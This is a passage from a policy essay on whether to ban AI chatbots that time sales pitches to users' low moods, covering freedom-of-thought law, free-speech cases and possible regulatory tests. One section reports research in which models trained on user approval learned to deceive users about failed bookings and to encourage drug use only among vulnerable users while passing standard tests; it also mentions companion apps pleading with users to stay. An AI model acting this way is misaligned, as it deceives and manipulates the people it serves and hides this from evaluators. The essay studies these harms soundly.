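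The problem gets worse if a ban can also violate the right. Suppose the government bans a chatbot that a man uses to think through his beliefs, and the ban counts as interfering with his thoughts. Then *B* is infinite as well, and the formula gives no answer. So a regulator who takes the right to be absolute still has to decide how likely an interference must be before it counts, as judges do with their "real risk" test for torture. That decision requires evidence about the technique.

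The formula also shows when it is worth getting more evidence. With the invented figures for mood timing, a regulator who thinks the technique is 10 percent likely to be harmful faces an expected loss of €900,000 whether she bans it or allows it. A trial that settled the matter would remove that loss, so it would be worth up to €900,000, ignoring any harm done in the meantime. At 5 percent, she would allow the technique and face an expected loss of €450,000, so the trial would be worth at most that. Evidence is most valuable when banning and allowing have the same expected loss, and an experiment with a shopping chatbot should cost far less than €900,000.

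### Whether to wait for evidence

AI researchers have been arguing about a more general version of this problem. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based AI policy". They wrote that a policy that commits governments heavily should address only risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

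One reason Casper and his co-authors give is that companies control much of the evidence and choose what to release. This is a fair description of online selling. Meta published a study showing that its ad-writing model got more clicks, which is good news for advertisers, but a company has far less reason to publish how many people regretted what they bought. They also point out that some effects are neglected simply because they are hard to measure. A gradual change in how someone thinks is surely one of these effects.

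They also compare AI with tobacco, where the industry called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". They criticise Bommasani's 2024 article for leaving out the industry ties of five of its authors. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The omission is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

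This supports Alegre less than it may seem to, because Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what companies may do with AI, while process rules limit how they go about it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since those rules produce the missing evidence and cost much less.

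Because a technique ban is a substantive rule, even these critics of waiting for evidence accept that thin evidence can count against Alegre's proposal. They would more readily support requiring the coat shop to record when its chatbot makes offers and which signals prompted them, and perhaps to compare timed offers with randomly timed ones and give the results to a regulator.

Such a requirement would also make it harder for companies to avoid looking for harm. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice warning companies that a written record of a danger can help the other side in court. A company would no longer gain an advantage by not looking if all companies had to keep these records.

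They describe the burden of process rules as light, but most of the rules they list apply to developers of the most advanced AI systems, who can afford compliance departments. A coat shop with six employees can't run a good experiment on its customers. The duty would make more sense for the firm that supplies the same chatbot to thousands of shops, which would also have enough customers to detect a small effect.

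Other people on the evidence-first side object to precaution itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, argue that there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions" about the risk from artificial general intelligence. That argument is much weaker against a ban on mood timing, because a large retailer could test the technique in a few weeks, whereas nobody can run a trial of human extinction. This helps both sides a little, since precaution about mood timing needn't rest on pure speculation for long, and a government that bans it without asking for a trial has less of an excuse.

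The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Supporters of evidence-based policy have called on governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Some also favor rules that state in advance how the government will respond to particular findings. For example, a government might announce that it will ban timing offers to customers' moods if a proper trial finds that customers who got such offers were much more likely to regret their purchases. People who disagree about what the trial will find could still agree to the rule.

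A stricter option is to prohibit mood timing until a company has shown in a supervised trial that the technique doesn't impair people's judgement, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. This seems reasonable for mood timing, because hardly anyone would miss it if the ban proved mistaken. It would be a bad rule for personalisation in general, because shops would need permission to suggest a windproof coat. Alegre might accept a temporary ban as a start, but she couldn't accept lifting it just because the technique proved profitable and popular.

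### What AI companies have promised

Some AI developers have set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks, which define the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. They have not agreed on whether to include persuasion. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. It dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its models for political campaigning.

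Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where the misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale.

That is an effects-based rule with a far higher bar than the EU's. It is meant for something like a campaign to manipulate a whole electorate, and Google DeepMind itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. The rule also concerns what a model can do, whereas mood timing depends mostly on what a business asks the model to do and which data it supplies. The coat shop could build its chatbot on a model nowhere near the threshold, because noticing that a customer sounds sad and offering her 15 percent off takes very little skill.

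## Objections from free expression and from state power

A ban on timing messages to a customer's mood would restrict even true statements, such as a shop's message that a coat is 15 percent off until midnight. Courts in most democracies would treat the ban as a restriction on speech and ask the government to justify it. The ban would also let officials decide which ways of changing people's minds are acceptable, and some governments already abuse that kind of power.

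### Tailored sales pitches at the US Supreme Court

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including much advertising. The closest American precedent for a ban on personalised persuasion is the Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). In that case, data companies bought pharmacies' records of what each doctor prescribed and supplied them to drug companies. The drug companies' sales representatives used the records to choose which doctors to visit and to adapt their pitches to each doctor's "styles, preferences, and attitudes". In 2007 Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

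The court struck down the law by six votes to three. Vermont had let researchers, journalists and the state itself use the same records, so the court concluded that the law singled out one kind of speech, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug companies. Vermont's lawyers argued that the sales visits strongly influenced what doctors prescribed. The court answered that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

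This suggests that better experiments may not make Alegre's ban easier to defend in America. The trial judge found evidence for Vermont's claim that the records helped companies sell more new drugs, but the Supreme Court held that a state can't restrict speech because it persuades people. By this reasoning, proof that mood timing sells coats would show only that the shop's speech is persuasive.

Alegre's argument is stronger than Vermont's because she objects to methods that bypass people's judgement, whether or not they sell anything. Some Vermont doctors accused the representatives of spying, and a few said they felt harassed, but some found the tailored pitches "very helpful", and the state didn't claim that the pitches were false or misleading. Doctors are also experienced customers who can refuse a visit, whereas the coat shop's customer can't refuse a tactic she doesn't know about.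 The court told Vermont that it could answer the drug companies with its own speech, but nobody can answer a pitch that only one customer sees.

These differences might matter, because the court qualified its statement about persuasion with the words "absent circumstances far from those presented here". But the justices seem very unlikely to treat a discount on a coat as such a circumstance.

Vermont also argued that it was regulating access to information, not speech. The court compared the law to a ban on trade magazines buying or using ink, so lawmakers couldn't save a ban on timing sales pitches to people's moods by describing it as a rule about data. But the court added that Vermont might have had a stronger case if it had prohibited nearly all sale and disclosure of the records. A general privacy law against inferring people's moods might therefore survive where a law against targeting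 sales pitches at sad people would fail, though it would still need an exception for health services.

### The demand for proof of harm

Alegre would have even more trouble with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn*, decided four days after *Sorrell*. California had banned shops from selling violent video games to children. The state admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but argued that its legislature could predict one based on competing psychological studies.

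The court held that a state that restricts speech because of its content must identify an "actual problem", and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Most of the studies showed only correlations, and the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The researcher California mainly relied on had conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced the same effects, but California hadn't restricted cartoons. The court considered this inconsistency alone enough to defeat the law.

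A ban on personalised persuasion would be inconsistent in much the same way. In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, personalisation increased persuasiveness far less than telling the model to use facts did. A judge who followed *Brown* would ask why the government had banned only the weaker technique. Alegre could answer that she objects to the method, whatever its strength, but the judge would then want evidence that the method bypasses anyone's judgement.

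California also argued that video games differ from books because players take part in the violence. The court replied that all good literature draws the reader in. Companies will surely cite this passage against the claim that chatbots are a new kind of threat, although a chatbot, unlike a novel, can detect signs that its user is having a hard time.

The best reply to *Brown* is that its demand for proof applies to rules about content. In an earlier case, *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the court let Congress rely on a prediction to justify requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, because that rule didn't depend on what the stations said. Even so, the court first sent the case back for more evidence, and upheld the rule only in 1997.

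A rule about method can be neutral in this sense. American law prohibits most automated calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the whole ban. The court struck down only an exception for calls collecting debts owed to the government, because it favoured one kind of message. A ban on mood timing could likewise apply to every unsolicited appeal, whether it came from a coat shop, a charity or a political party.

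This suits Alegre, who wants one rule for every sphere. But the rule would then restrict election campaigns, and American judges protect political speech more strongly than any other kind. A legislature could avoid that by limiting the ban to commercial speech, which gets less protection. Under the usual test, a government may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product if the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. However, *Sorrell* treated marketing as a category of content, so the narrower ban would no longer be content-neutral.

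The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, which probably gives the narrow ban its best chance in America. A lawyer could argue that a shop deceives its customer when it waits for her to feel low and then presents an offer as a lucky coincidence. The Nevada judge in the Judas Priest case reasoned similarly when he refused to protect hidden messages. The lawyer would have a harder time if the shop's chatbot simply stated a real discount and a real deadline.

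Free speech is a weaker obstacle in Europe, where Alegre hoped to see her ban. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on all political advertising on television and radio. The ban had stopped a campaign group from showing a television advert about the treatment of primates. The court accepted that a legislature may sometimes choose a general rule over case-by-case decisions, and took into account that the group could still campaign in other media. A ban on mood timing would leave the shop even more freedom, because it could make the same offer in the same chat at another moment. But European judges would probably find a ban on all personalised persuasion disproportionate.

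### Whether chatbot output is speech

These objections assume that a chatbot's output is somebody's speech. An American judge questioned this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had caused his death.

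The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. It compared its characters to computer-controlled video game characters, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. Courthouse News reported that she wrote the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" and needed to show how its chatbots resembled protected media, not just that they did.

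The ruling was narrower than Akin Gump's title suggests. Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", which left the company free to argue the point again. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. The two sides later settled on confidential terms, so no higher court reviewed her decision, and it doesn't bind other judges.

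The free speech group FIRE argued in a brief that she had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called it unfortunate that the answer might be "no."

Other American decisions are mixed. Cheong discusses a 2014 case in which activists accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of suppressing material about China's democracy movement. A federal judge in New York held that Baidu's choice of results was a protected editorial judgement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said much the same about social media companies that apply their own standards to what they publish. But it did not decide whether this also applied to feeds whose software responds only to users' behaviour, giving them whatever they seem to want.

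Software that learns by itself to approach sad people may belong in that undecided category, since nobody at the shop made an editorial judgement to target them. But this might not help a regulator much, because the message that coats are 15 percent off is the shop's own speech whichever software picks the moment to send it. Doubts about chatbot output matter more for a companion chatbot that generates its own pleas.

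### The listener's own freedom of thought

Character Technologies also argued that the court order the mother wanted would violate its users' right to receive speech, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. The order would have fundamentally changed how the chatbots worked. The argument is convenient for the company, but users could make it too.

People do much of their thinking by asking questions and arguing. Shaheed quotes the US Supreme Court's remark that "speech is the beginning of thought", and a similar remark by Canada's highest court. If someone uses a chatbot to work out what she believes, a government that restricts what the chatbot may tell her could be interfering with her thoughts.

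A broad ban could stop a chatbot from persuading a man that NASA didn't fake the moon landings. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people explained to a chatbot why they believed a conspiracy theory, and its replies reduced their belief by about 20 percent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This was personalised persuasion, because the chatbot had instructions to change each person's mind and used what they had said about their beliefs to do so. A rule against all personalised persuasion would prohibit it, leaving alternatives such as leaflets, which can't respond to each person's reasons.

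An absolute right makes this objection stronger, because a state's own interference is harder to excuse than its failure to stop a company's. If a ban prevents the man from having a conversation he would use to test his beliefs, and that counts as interference, the government has violated his right directly. It couldn't justify this by saying that it was protecting other people from manipulation. Alegre's premise that the right is absolute would then count more against her ban than for it.

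She can reply by separating what the listener wants from what the company adds. The man wants someone to take his reasons seriously, and a rule against exploiting low moods wouldn't affect that conversation. Nor would it deprive the coat shop's customer of any fact or argument, since the customer could still ask about coats and discounts at midnight, however sad she felt. The listener's interest is therefore a very good reason to reject a general ban on personalised persuasion, but not a good reason to let companies time their persuasion to people's low moods.

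A recovering gambler might ask a chatbot to listen for signs that he is about to gamble and talk him out of it. The chatbot would be reading his mood and timing its persuasion to it, and he would have every right to be angry if the government stopped it. The ban needs an exception for people who ask for this kind of help, and ticking a box at sign-up wouldn't count as asking.

The Vermont law in *Sorrell* let doctors consent to the use of their records for marketing, but if a doctor refused, people whose message the state supported could still use his records. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a "contrived choice". To avoid this problem, an exception for the gambler should apply equally whether he wants help from a health service, a church or a company.

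Cheong thinks free speech law itself should do more for listeners. *Balancing Free Speech & Safety*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, summarises a speech in which she called for a "Human-Centered First Amendment". She argued that American courts have protected the speech of schools, libraries and the media largely because it serves the public. In her view, AI companies could have speech rights too, but the law could limit those rights when their systems distort how people think.

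One of her precedents is a 1982 case about a school board that removed books from its libraries, in which several justices recognised the students' right to receive ideas. Another is the principle that a speaker has less freedom when the audience can't get away. She suggested that people may already be captive to about seven large AI companies. That seems doubtful for the coat shop's customer, who can close the page, but it is more plausible for someone who relies on one assistant for work, news and advice.

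In *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, Cheong (2024) admits that under current law, companies might well win a challenge to rules against manipulation. She bases the listener's right on freedom of thought, but writes that the right's absolute status "warrants reconsideration" because it makes the right too inflexible to use. She would have courts weigh the speaker's interests against the listener's, considering factors such as whether the speaker has a monopoly and whether the listener has other sources. Alegre could not adopt this approach without giving up the right's absolute status.

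Cheong doesn't propose a technique ban either. Her definition of manipulation covers subtle influence that the user isn't fully aware of, even if nobody intended it. That would include the ordinary biases a model picks up from its training data, so a government that banned all such influence would have to ban every chatbot. She considers it unrealistic to eliminate manipulation entirely. She suggests review boards inside AI companies, like the ones that approve research on human subjects, and a code of professional ethics for AI developers.

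### "Mind control" in Moscow

Governments have already used accusations of mind control against people they dislike. In 2004 a Moscow court dissolved the city's community of Jehovah's Witnesses and banned its activities. The Russian courts held, among other things, that the community had violated citizens' freedom of conscience by subjecting them to psychological pressure and "mind control". They claimed to protect the same part of human rights law that Alegre relies on.

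In *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow v. Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the Moscow community's freedom of religion and association. It said that mind control had no "generally accepted and scientific definition" and that the Russian courts hadn't given one in their judgments. It also found it remarkable that those courts hadn't named anyone whose freedom of conscience the community had violated through mind control techniques. Members had testified that they chose their religion freely.

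The ruling didn't protect the Jehovah's Witnesses for long. In 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned them throughout the country as extremists. In 2022 the European court ruled against that ban too, but by then Russia had left the Council of Europe.

McCarthy-Jones (2024), in *Freedom of thought is threatened by states, big tech and even ourselves*, warns that an absolute right to freedom of thought could override other important concerns, and that activists could use it to silence opponents by claiming that their speech manipulates people. He wants a strong right to freedom of thought, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

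The same article shows how broadly the right might apply. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, and McCarthy-Jones suggests that listing them alphabetically arguably violates voters' freedom of thought. A party that lost an election could use that argument to contest the result. Experts had already warned Shaheed against prohibiting all alteration of thought.

Governments also have reasons to want control over chatbots in particular. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Cheong describes media reports that Baidu's chatbot avoided criticising Chinese policies while readily criticising other countries. A government with a broad law against manipulation could censor chatbots in the same way and call it protecting people's minds, just by deciding that a chatbot manipulates its users when it tells them about Tibetan independence.

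Alegre's best answer is that her ban concerns methods, and a good rule about methods doesn't require anyone to decide whether a belief is true or dangerous. An official enforcing a ban on timing messages to people's moods would check what triggered a message without having to judge its content, and would find it difficult to use the rule against a newspaper or a book. The Moscow prosecutors' accusation was much more useful to them because nobody could say exactly what it meant.

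When French legislators wrote a law on sects in 2001, they dropped a proposed offence of "mental manipulation" after churches and human rights groups objected that it was too vague. The law instead punished people who abuse someone's weakness or psychological subjection to lead them into a seriously harmful act. This is more precise, but partly because it requires serious harm, which Alegre doesn't want to require.

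A precise technique ban also fails to answer the European court's other complaint, that Russia hadn't found a single victim. The lack of victims helped the judges see that the accusation was unfounded. A technique ban doesn't require a victim, so judges couldn't use the lack of one to recognize a false case. A false case would do less damage if the government could only fine a shop for how it times discounts, and couldn't dissolve a religious community.

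A government can abuse even a neutral rule by enforcing it selectively. A ruling party might inspect the opposition's fundraising chatbot every month and never inspect its own. Tax law carries the same risk and is not abolished for it, but a rule about persuasion also gives officials access to how their opponents campaign. Applying the rule to the government's own messages would help. Vermont's law failed partly because the state kept for itself a tool it had denied to drug companies.

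Religion is a harder case for a rule that applies in every sphere. Suppose a church runs a chatbot that recognises when a woman is grieving, comforts her, and invites her to a Sunday service. The chatbot has inferred a low mood and timed an appeal to it, much as the coat shop did. Many people would see this as kindness, and some would see it as preying on the bereaved. If a rule prohibited the practice, a government could use that rule to harass the church.

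Limiting the ban to selling would exempt the church, political parties and the conversation about the moon landings. It would also let European governments use their wider freedom to regulate commerce. In America it would make the rule less neutral, but a neutral rule would have to restrict political campaigns and religious outreach too. Alegre would have to give up her single rule for every sphere. These objections give a legislature more reason to prohibit mood timing in shops than in election campaigns, even though a manipulated vote may matter far more than a manipulated purchase of a coat.

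## How to write a test for a prohibited technique

Alegre's best answer to the danger of state abuse was that a rule about methods can be precise. To be precise, the rule needs a test that an inspector can apply to the coat shop's chatbot without finding out whether its pitches work. She could look at what the system infers about people, what its makers built it to do, whether its influence depends on secrecy, whether people agreed to it, or what its messages contain.

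### Inferred moods and vulnerabilities

One possible wording is: *a system must not decide what to say to someone, or when to say it, based on an inference about their mood or psychological vulnerability.* The coat shop breaks this rule when its software judges that the customer is feeling low and times an offer for that moment, whether or not she buys anything.

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026), the most detailed proposal along these lines, begins with an employer who receives a score describing a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score might come from brain signals recorded by a wearable device, or from the applicant's writing and old posts. It harms the applicant equally either way, but recent privacy laws in California and Colorado add special protection only for data measured from the nervous system.

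Horiuchi would apply the same rules whatever the source of the data. The rules would apply when software produces a score, label or similar output, someone treats that output as evidence of how a person thinks or feels, and the output can be linked to that person. Nobody would have to prove that the inference was correct or that it caused harm.

The obvious way to evade such a rule is to rename the "low mood" score "purchase propensity". Horiuchi anticipates this, and would judge a score by how a company uses it, whatever its name. But the proposal leaves a serious gap, because it exempts ordinary personalisation based only on what people choose or do, and doesn't cover a variable merely because it correlates with a mental state. If the shop's software learned by itself that short messages late at night predict sales, the shop could say it had only responded to its customers' behaviour.

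Horiuchi's proposal probably wouldn't ban the coat shop's technique. It presumptively prohibits secret profiling only if the profile concerns a "core attribute", such as mental health or religion, and the company uses it for a major decision or for manipulation. Having one awful week is unlikely to count as a core attribute. The shop would probably face only the lowest of three tiers of duties, which would require it to tell customers about the inference and let them delete it. If the shop had inferred that the customer was clinically depressed and exploited that, the proposal would presumptively prohibit the technique.

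To check for mood inference, an inspector would start with the design documents, which should record what signals the chatbot receives and how it is told to use them. She needs to check both. Before their virtual reality experiment, Wei and colleagues asked four researchers to judge whether a chatbot's replies adapted to a person's emotions. When the chatbot had both body readings and an instruction to use them, the judges saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements. They saw it in 38 when the chatbot had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the readings. Newer models, however, may adapt to signs of emotion without being told to.

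Screenshots would be much less useful. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, distinguishes tricks that anyone can see on a screen, such as pre-ticked boxes, from manipulation built into a system's architecture, which takes technical expertise to uncover. A screenshot of the coat shop's chat would show an ordinary discount.

### Training and instructions

Another rule might be that *a company must not train, tune or instruct a system to change people's beliefs or purchases.* The word "instruct" is necessary because a small shop will usually buy a general-purpose model and write instructions for it, without training anything. The evidence would be those instructions and, for companies that train models, a record of what the training rewarded.

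A company could evade this rule by choosing a more innocent goal, such as customer satisfaction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Some models learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, and others to falsely tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

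In one version, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before. The researchers had described the vulnerable users in ways that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, so real vulnerable people might be harder to pick out. Even so, a chatbot can clearly be harmful when its goal sounds harmless.

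The rule would also prohibit many things nobody should object to. A clinic that tells its chatbot to persuade patients to take their blood pressure tablets would break it, and so would researchers who tell a chatbot to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Training goals are useful evidence of a company's intent, but wanting to persuade people isn't wrong in itself.

### Disclosure

If manipulation depends on concealment, the rule could be that a system must not influence people in a way that would stop working if they knew about it. This is attractive because it would prohibit the hidden brand messages that failed in a Dutch experiment once people knew about them, and it seems to allow honest argument.

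But an inspector can't apply this rule by reading documents. She needs an experiment in which some people, chosen at random, learn how the system is trying to influence them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports one with 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had instructions to argue for a policy using facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice, another saw a label saying the chatbot was AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

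Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw the AI label, but by only 6.3 among those who saw the instructions. The label presumably made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to AI.

Half of the influence remained after disclosure, so it isn't clear whether this chatbot passes. The inspector would need a threshold for how much influence has to remain, and would have to measure the effect with and without disclosure. A technique ban was supposed to make both steps unnecessary.

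A technique can also pass the test because it doesn't work, which is a strange result. If timing pitches to low moods has no effect on anyone, the shop's customers will behave the same way whether or not they know about the timing, so the shop passes.

The test may also catch the wrong techniques. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied on facts and still lost half of its effect, although people may have been reacting to the news that it was hiding its purpose. Flattery seems to keep much more of its effect when people are warned about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot told to take their side. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but had no clear effect on how right they felt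 or how willing they were to make amends.

People can also notice a technique without being warned about it and still go along with it. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* recognised that an assistant was tailoring its advice to their situation and acknowledged that this influenced them.

A company that wanted to pass the test could write a notice that few people take in. Even with "Sponsored" labels and a warning, people in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues scored only 35 percent on a measure of whether they could tell which books the chatbot had favoured. The company could also measure whichever outcome made it most likely to pass. After Wei and colleagues told people about the body sensors, the sensors added less to how persuasive people found the chatbot (0.33 points on a seven-point scale, down from 1.42), but there was no clear sign that their effect on opinions had shrunk.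 The disclosure always came halfway through, so some of the change may reflect the order of the conversations.

### Consent

A rule based on consent could allow a system to use a technique on someone only if she has agreed to that technique. This is the easiest rule to check, because an inspector only has to look at the consent screens and the records of who agreed. But companies can also evade it more easily than any other rule, by putting the agreement in their terms of service.

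Requiring a separate and specific question would help. The coat shop would have to ask, "May we look for signs that you're feeling low and make you offers then?" Hardly anyone would say yes, which is a fairly good argument against the practice. Horiuchi would also have regulators check whether people who refuse lose access to something important that they can't get elsewhere. The safeguards in UNESCO's nonbinding 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, Horiuchi explains, address targeted advertising without free and informed consent. They also cover data that allow inferences about mental states, even if the data don't come from the brain.

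But people don't normally ask permission before persuading each other. The doctor didn't ask her patient whether she could mention his hill walking, and it would have been odd if she had. A strict consent rule would prohibit a chatbot from making the same argument without permission. Consent therefore works better as an exception to a ban that has some other basis, as it did for the smoker who asked a hypnotherapist for help.

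### Reasons the person can assess

The remaining rule, which concerns the message itself, is that *an appeal must give the person relevant reasons she can assess.* *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) provides the best-developed basis for this rule by distinguishing rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to undermine someone's decision-making.

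They separate the harm done by the process of manipulation from any harm caused by its outcome, and concentrate on the process, partly because it is easier to address. They then rank mechanisms of persuasion by their risk of harm from the process. Deception and tactics such as threats and gaslighting rank highest, and personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting a true argument to someone's interests needn't undermine their judgement.

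Most of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes much of its money from personalised advertising, so the ranking is convenient for their employer. The ranking still seems right about the doctor's argument. It is less helpful with the coat shop, because El-Sayed and colleagues put adapting to someone's mood in the same low-risk category, personalisation, as remembering that she likes trains. They do warn that personalisation can make manipulation more effective, for example by helping a system frighten an anxious person.

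An inspector could have an AI model read the chatbot's logs and mark manipulative messages. Akbulut and colleagues did this for eight tactics after checking the model's judgements against human ratings of 499 replies. They used the model only on conversations about public policy, where they had tested its accuracy. The inspector would have to test it again for conversations about other subjects, such as coats.

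A company could evade the rule by adding reasons, all of which could be true. The coat shop's chatbot might mention the wool content before the discount, or list so many facts that nobody could check them all. It could also choose its reasons selectively, as the e-book chatbot did.

The coat shop hardly needs to evade the rule, because "15 percent off until midnight" is a relevant reason that the customer can assess in seconds. She might object to the timing of the message, which doesn't appear in its text. Most perfume adverts, however, would break the rule. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because people often mix the two. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames clients about their bodies.

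### Posing as a customer

An inspector can also test a chatbot from outside. She could write two scripts that ask the same questions about the same coat at the same time of night, and mention an awful week in only one of them. She would run each script many times, because chatbots vary their answers. Suppose the chatbot makes its offer in 50 percent of the conversations that mention the awful week and 30 percent of the others. With about 95 conversations of each kind, she would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The test would measure only what the chatbot does, so she wouldn't need to know whether anyone bought a coat.

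De Freitas and colleagues similarly audited six companion apps with a simulated user. One of them, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none of the manipulative tactics. That makes it harder for the makers of the other five to argue that such tactics are unavoidable in companion chatbots.

Researchers already use fake accounts to study social media. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes accounts run by AI agents, which let researchers vary who a user appears to be separately from how she behaves. This would help an inspector find out whether a shop responds to sadness or just to short messages. But the accounts have to look real. Those used in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) had American home internet addresses with matching language and time zone settings, and the researchers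 checked before each session that TikTok hadn't banned them.

Fake customers can easily miss a rare vulnerability. If a chatbot exploits only 2 percent of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an inspector who created accounts at random would need 149 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such user. She would do better to deliberately create accounts that look vulnerable, but she might not guess which vulnerability the software exploits.

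Tests with fake customers can also make a chatbot look more manipulative than it is. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics more often in conversations with simulated people than in those with real people, so an inspector should compare the test results with the company's logs of real conversations.

Outside auditors often can't send a chatbot thousands of messages automatically. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests typing the questions by hand, or building a copy by extracting the chatbot's instructions and giving them to a publicly available model. Auditors should then check that the copy behaves like the original. A copy of the coat shop's chatbot might be misleading, because it would lack any separate software that decides when to send offers.

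If the company cooperates, the inspector could run a cleaner test by replaying stored conversations through the system with the mood signal on and then off, as Wei and colleagues did in live conversations, to see whether the offers change. If the system has no separate mood signal, she would have to go back to her two scripts.

### The tests on four cases

Suppose the law should allow a clinic's chatbot to make the honest argument about hill walking and another chatbot to argue a man out of his belief that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose it should prohibit an AI companion from begging a user to stay after she has said goodbye, and also prohibit the coat shop's timing. A retailer might dispute the last, but all four are reasonable aims for a rule like Alegre's.

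The table assumes that the clinic told its chatbot to persuade patients, that the companion begs all users, not just lonely ones, and that nobody specifically agreed to the technique.

| Test | Honest tailored argument | Moon landings chatbot | Pleading companion | Coat shop | Wrongly banned | Wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred mood or vulnerability | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | 0 | 1 |
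| Training and instructions | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Banned | 2 | 1 |
| Disclosure | Possibly banned | Possibly banned | Unknown | Unknown | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Specific consent | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | 2 | 0 |
| Assessable reasons | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | 0 | 1 |

The companion passes the training test because its developer wants users to stay longer, and the test covers only beliefs and purchases. Adding time spent to the rule would ban the companion, but also most computer games. The consent test either bans everything, in its strict form, or permits everything, if ticking a box counts as consent. Deciding any of the four cases under the disclosure test would require a new experiment.

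The mood test and the reasons test do best, and each catches the case that the other misses. A rule that banned anything failing either test would classify all four cases correctly. But four cases is a small sample, and the rule would also ban the perfume adverts.

The mood test would also ban some practices that a regulator should want but that aren't in the table. It would stop a health service's chatbot from offering a helpline number to someone who sounds desperate, and a shop from holding back its offers when a customer seems distressed, because both use an inferred mood to decide what to say or when.

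### A narrow rule

These problems are easier to fix than those of the other tests, so the mood test is probably the best place to start. A legislature might write:

> A business must not use signs of a person's low mood, distress or psychological vulnerability to decide when or how to urge that person to spend money. It also must not supply or use a system that foreseeably does this, unless it has taken reasonable steps to prevent it.
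>
> This rule does not apply if:
>
> 1. the person specifically asked for appeals of this kind and can stop them at any time;
> 2. a health professional responsible for the person's care recommends treatment on clinical grounds; or
> 3. the business uses the signs only to make fewer or gentler appeals, or to direct the person to free help.

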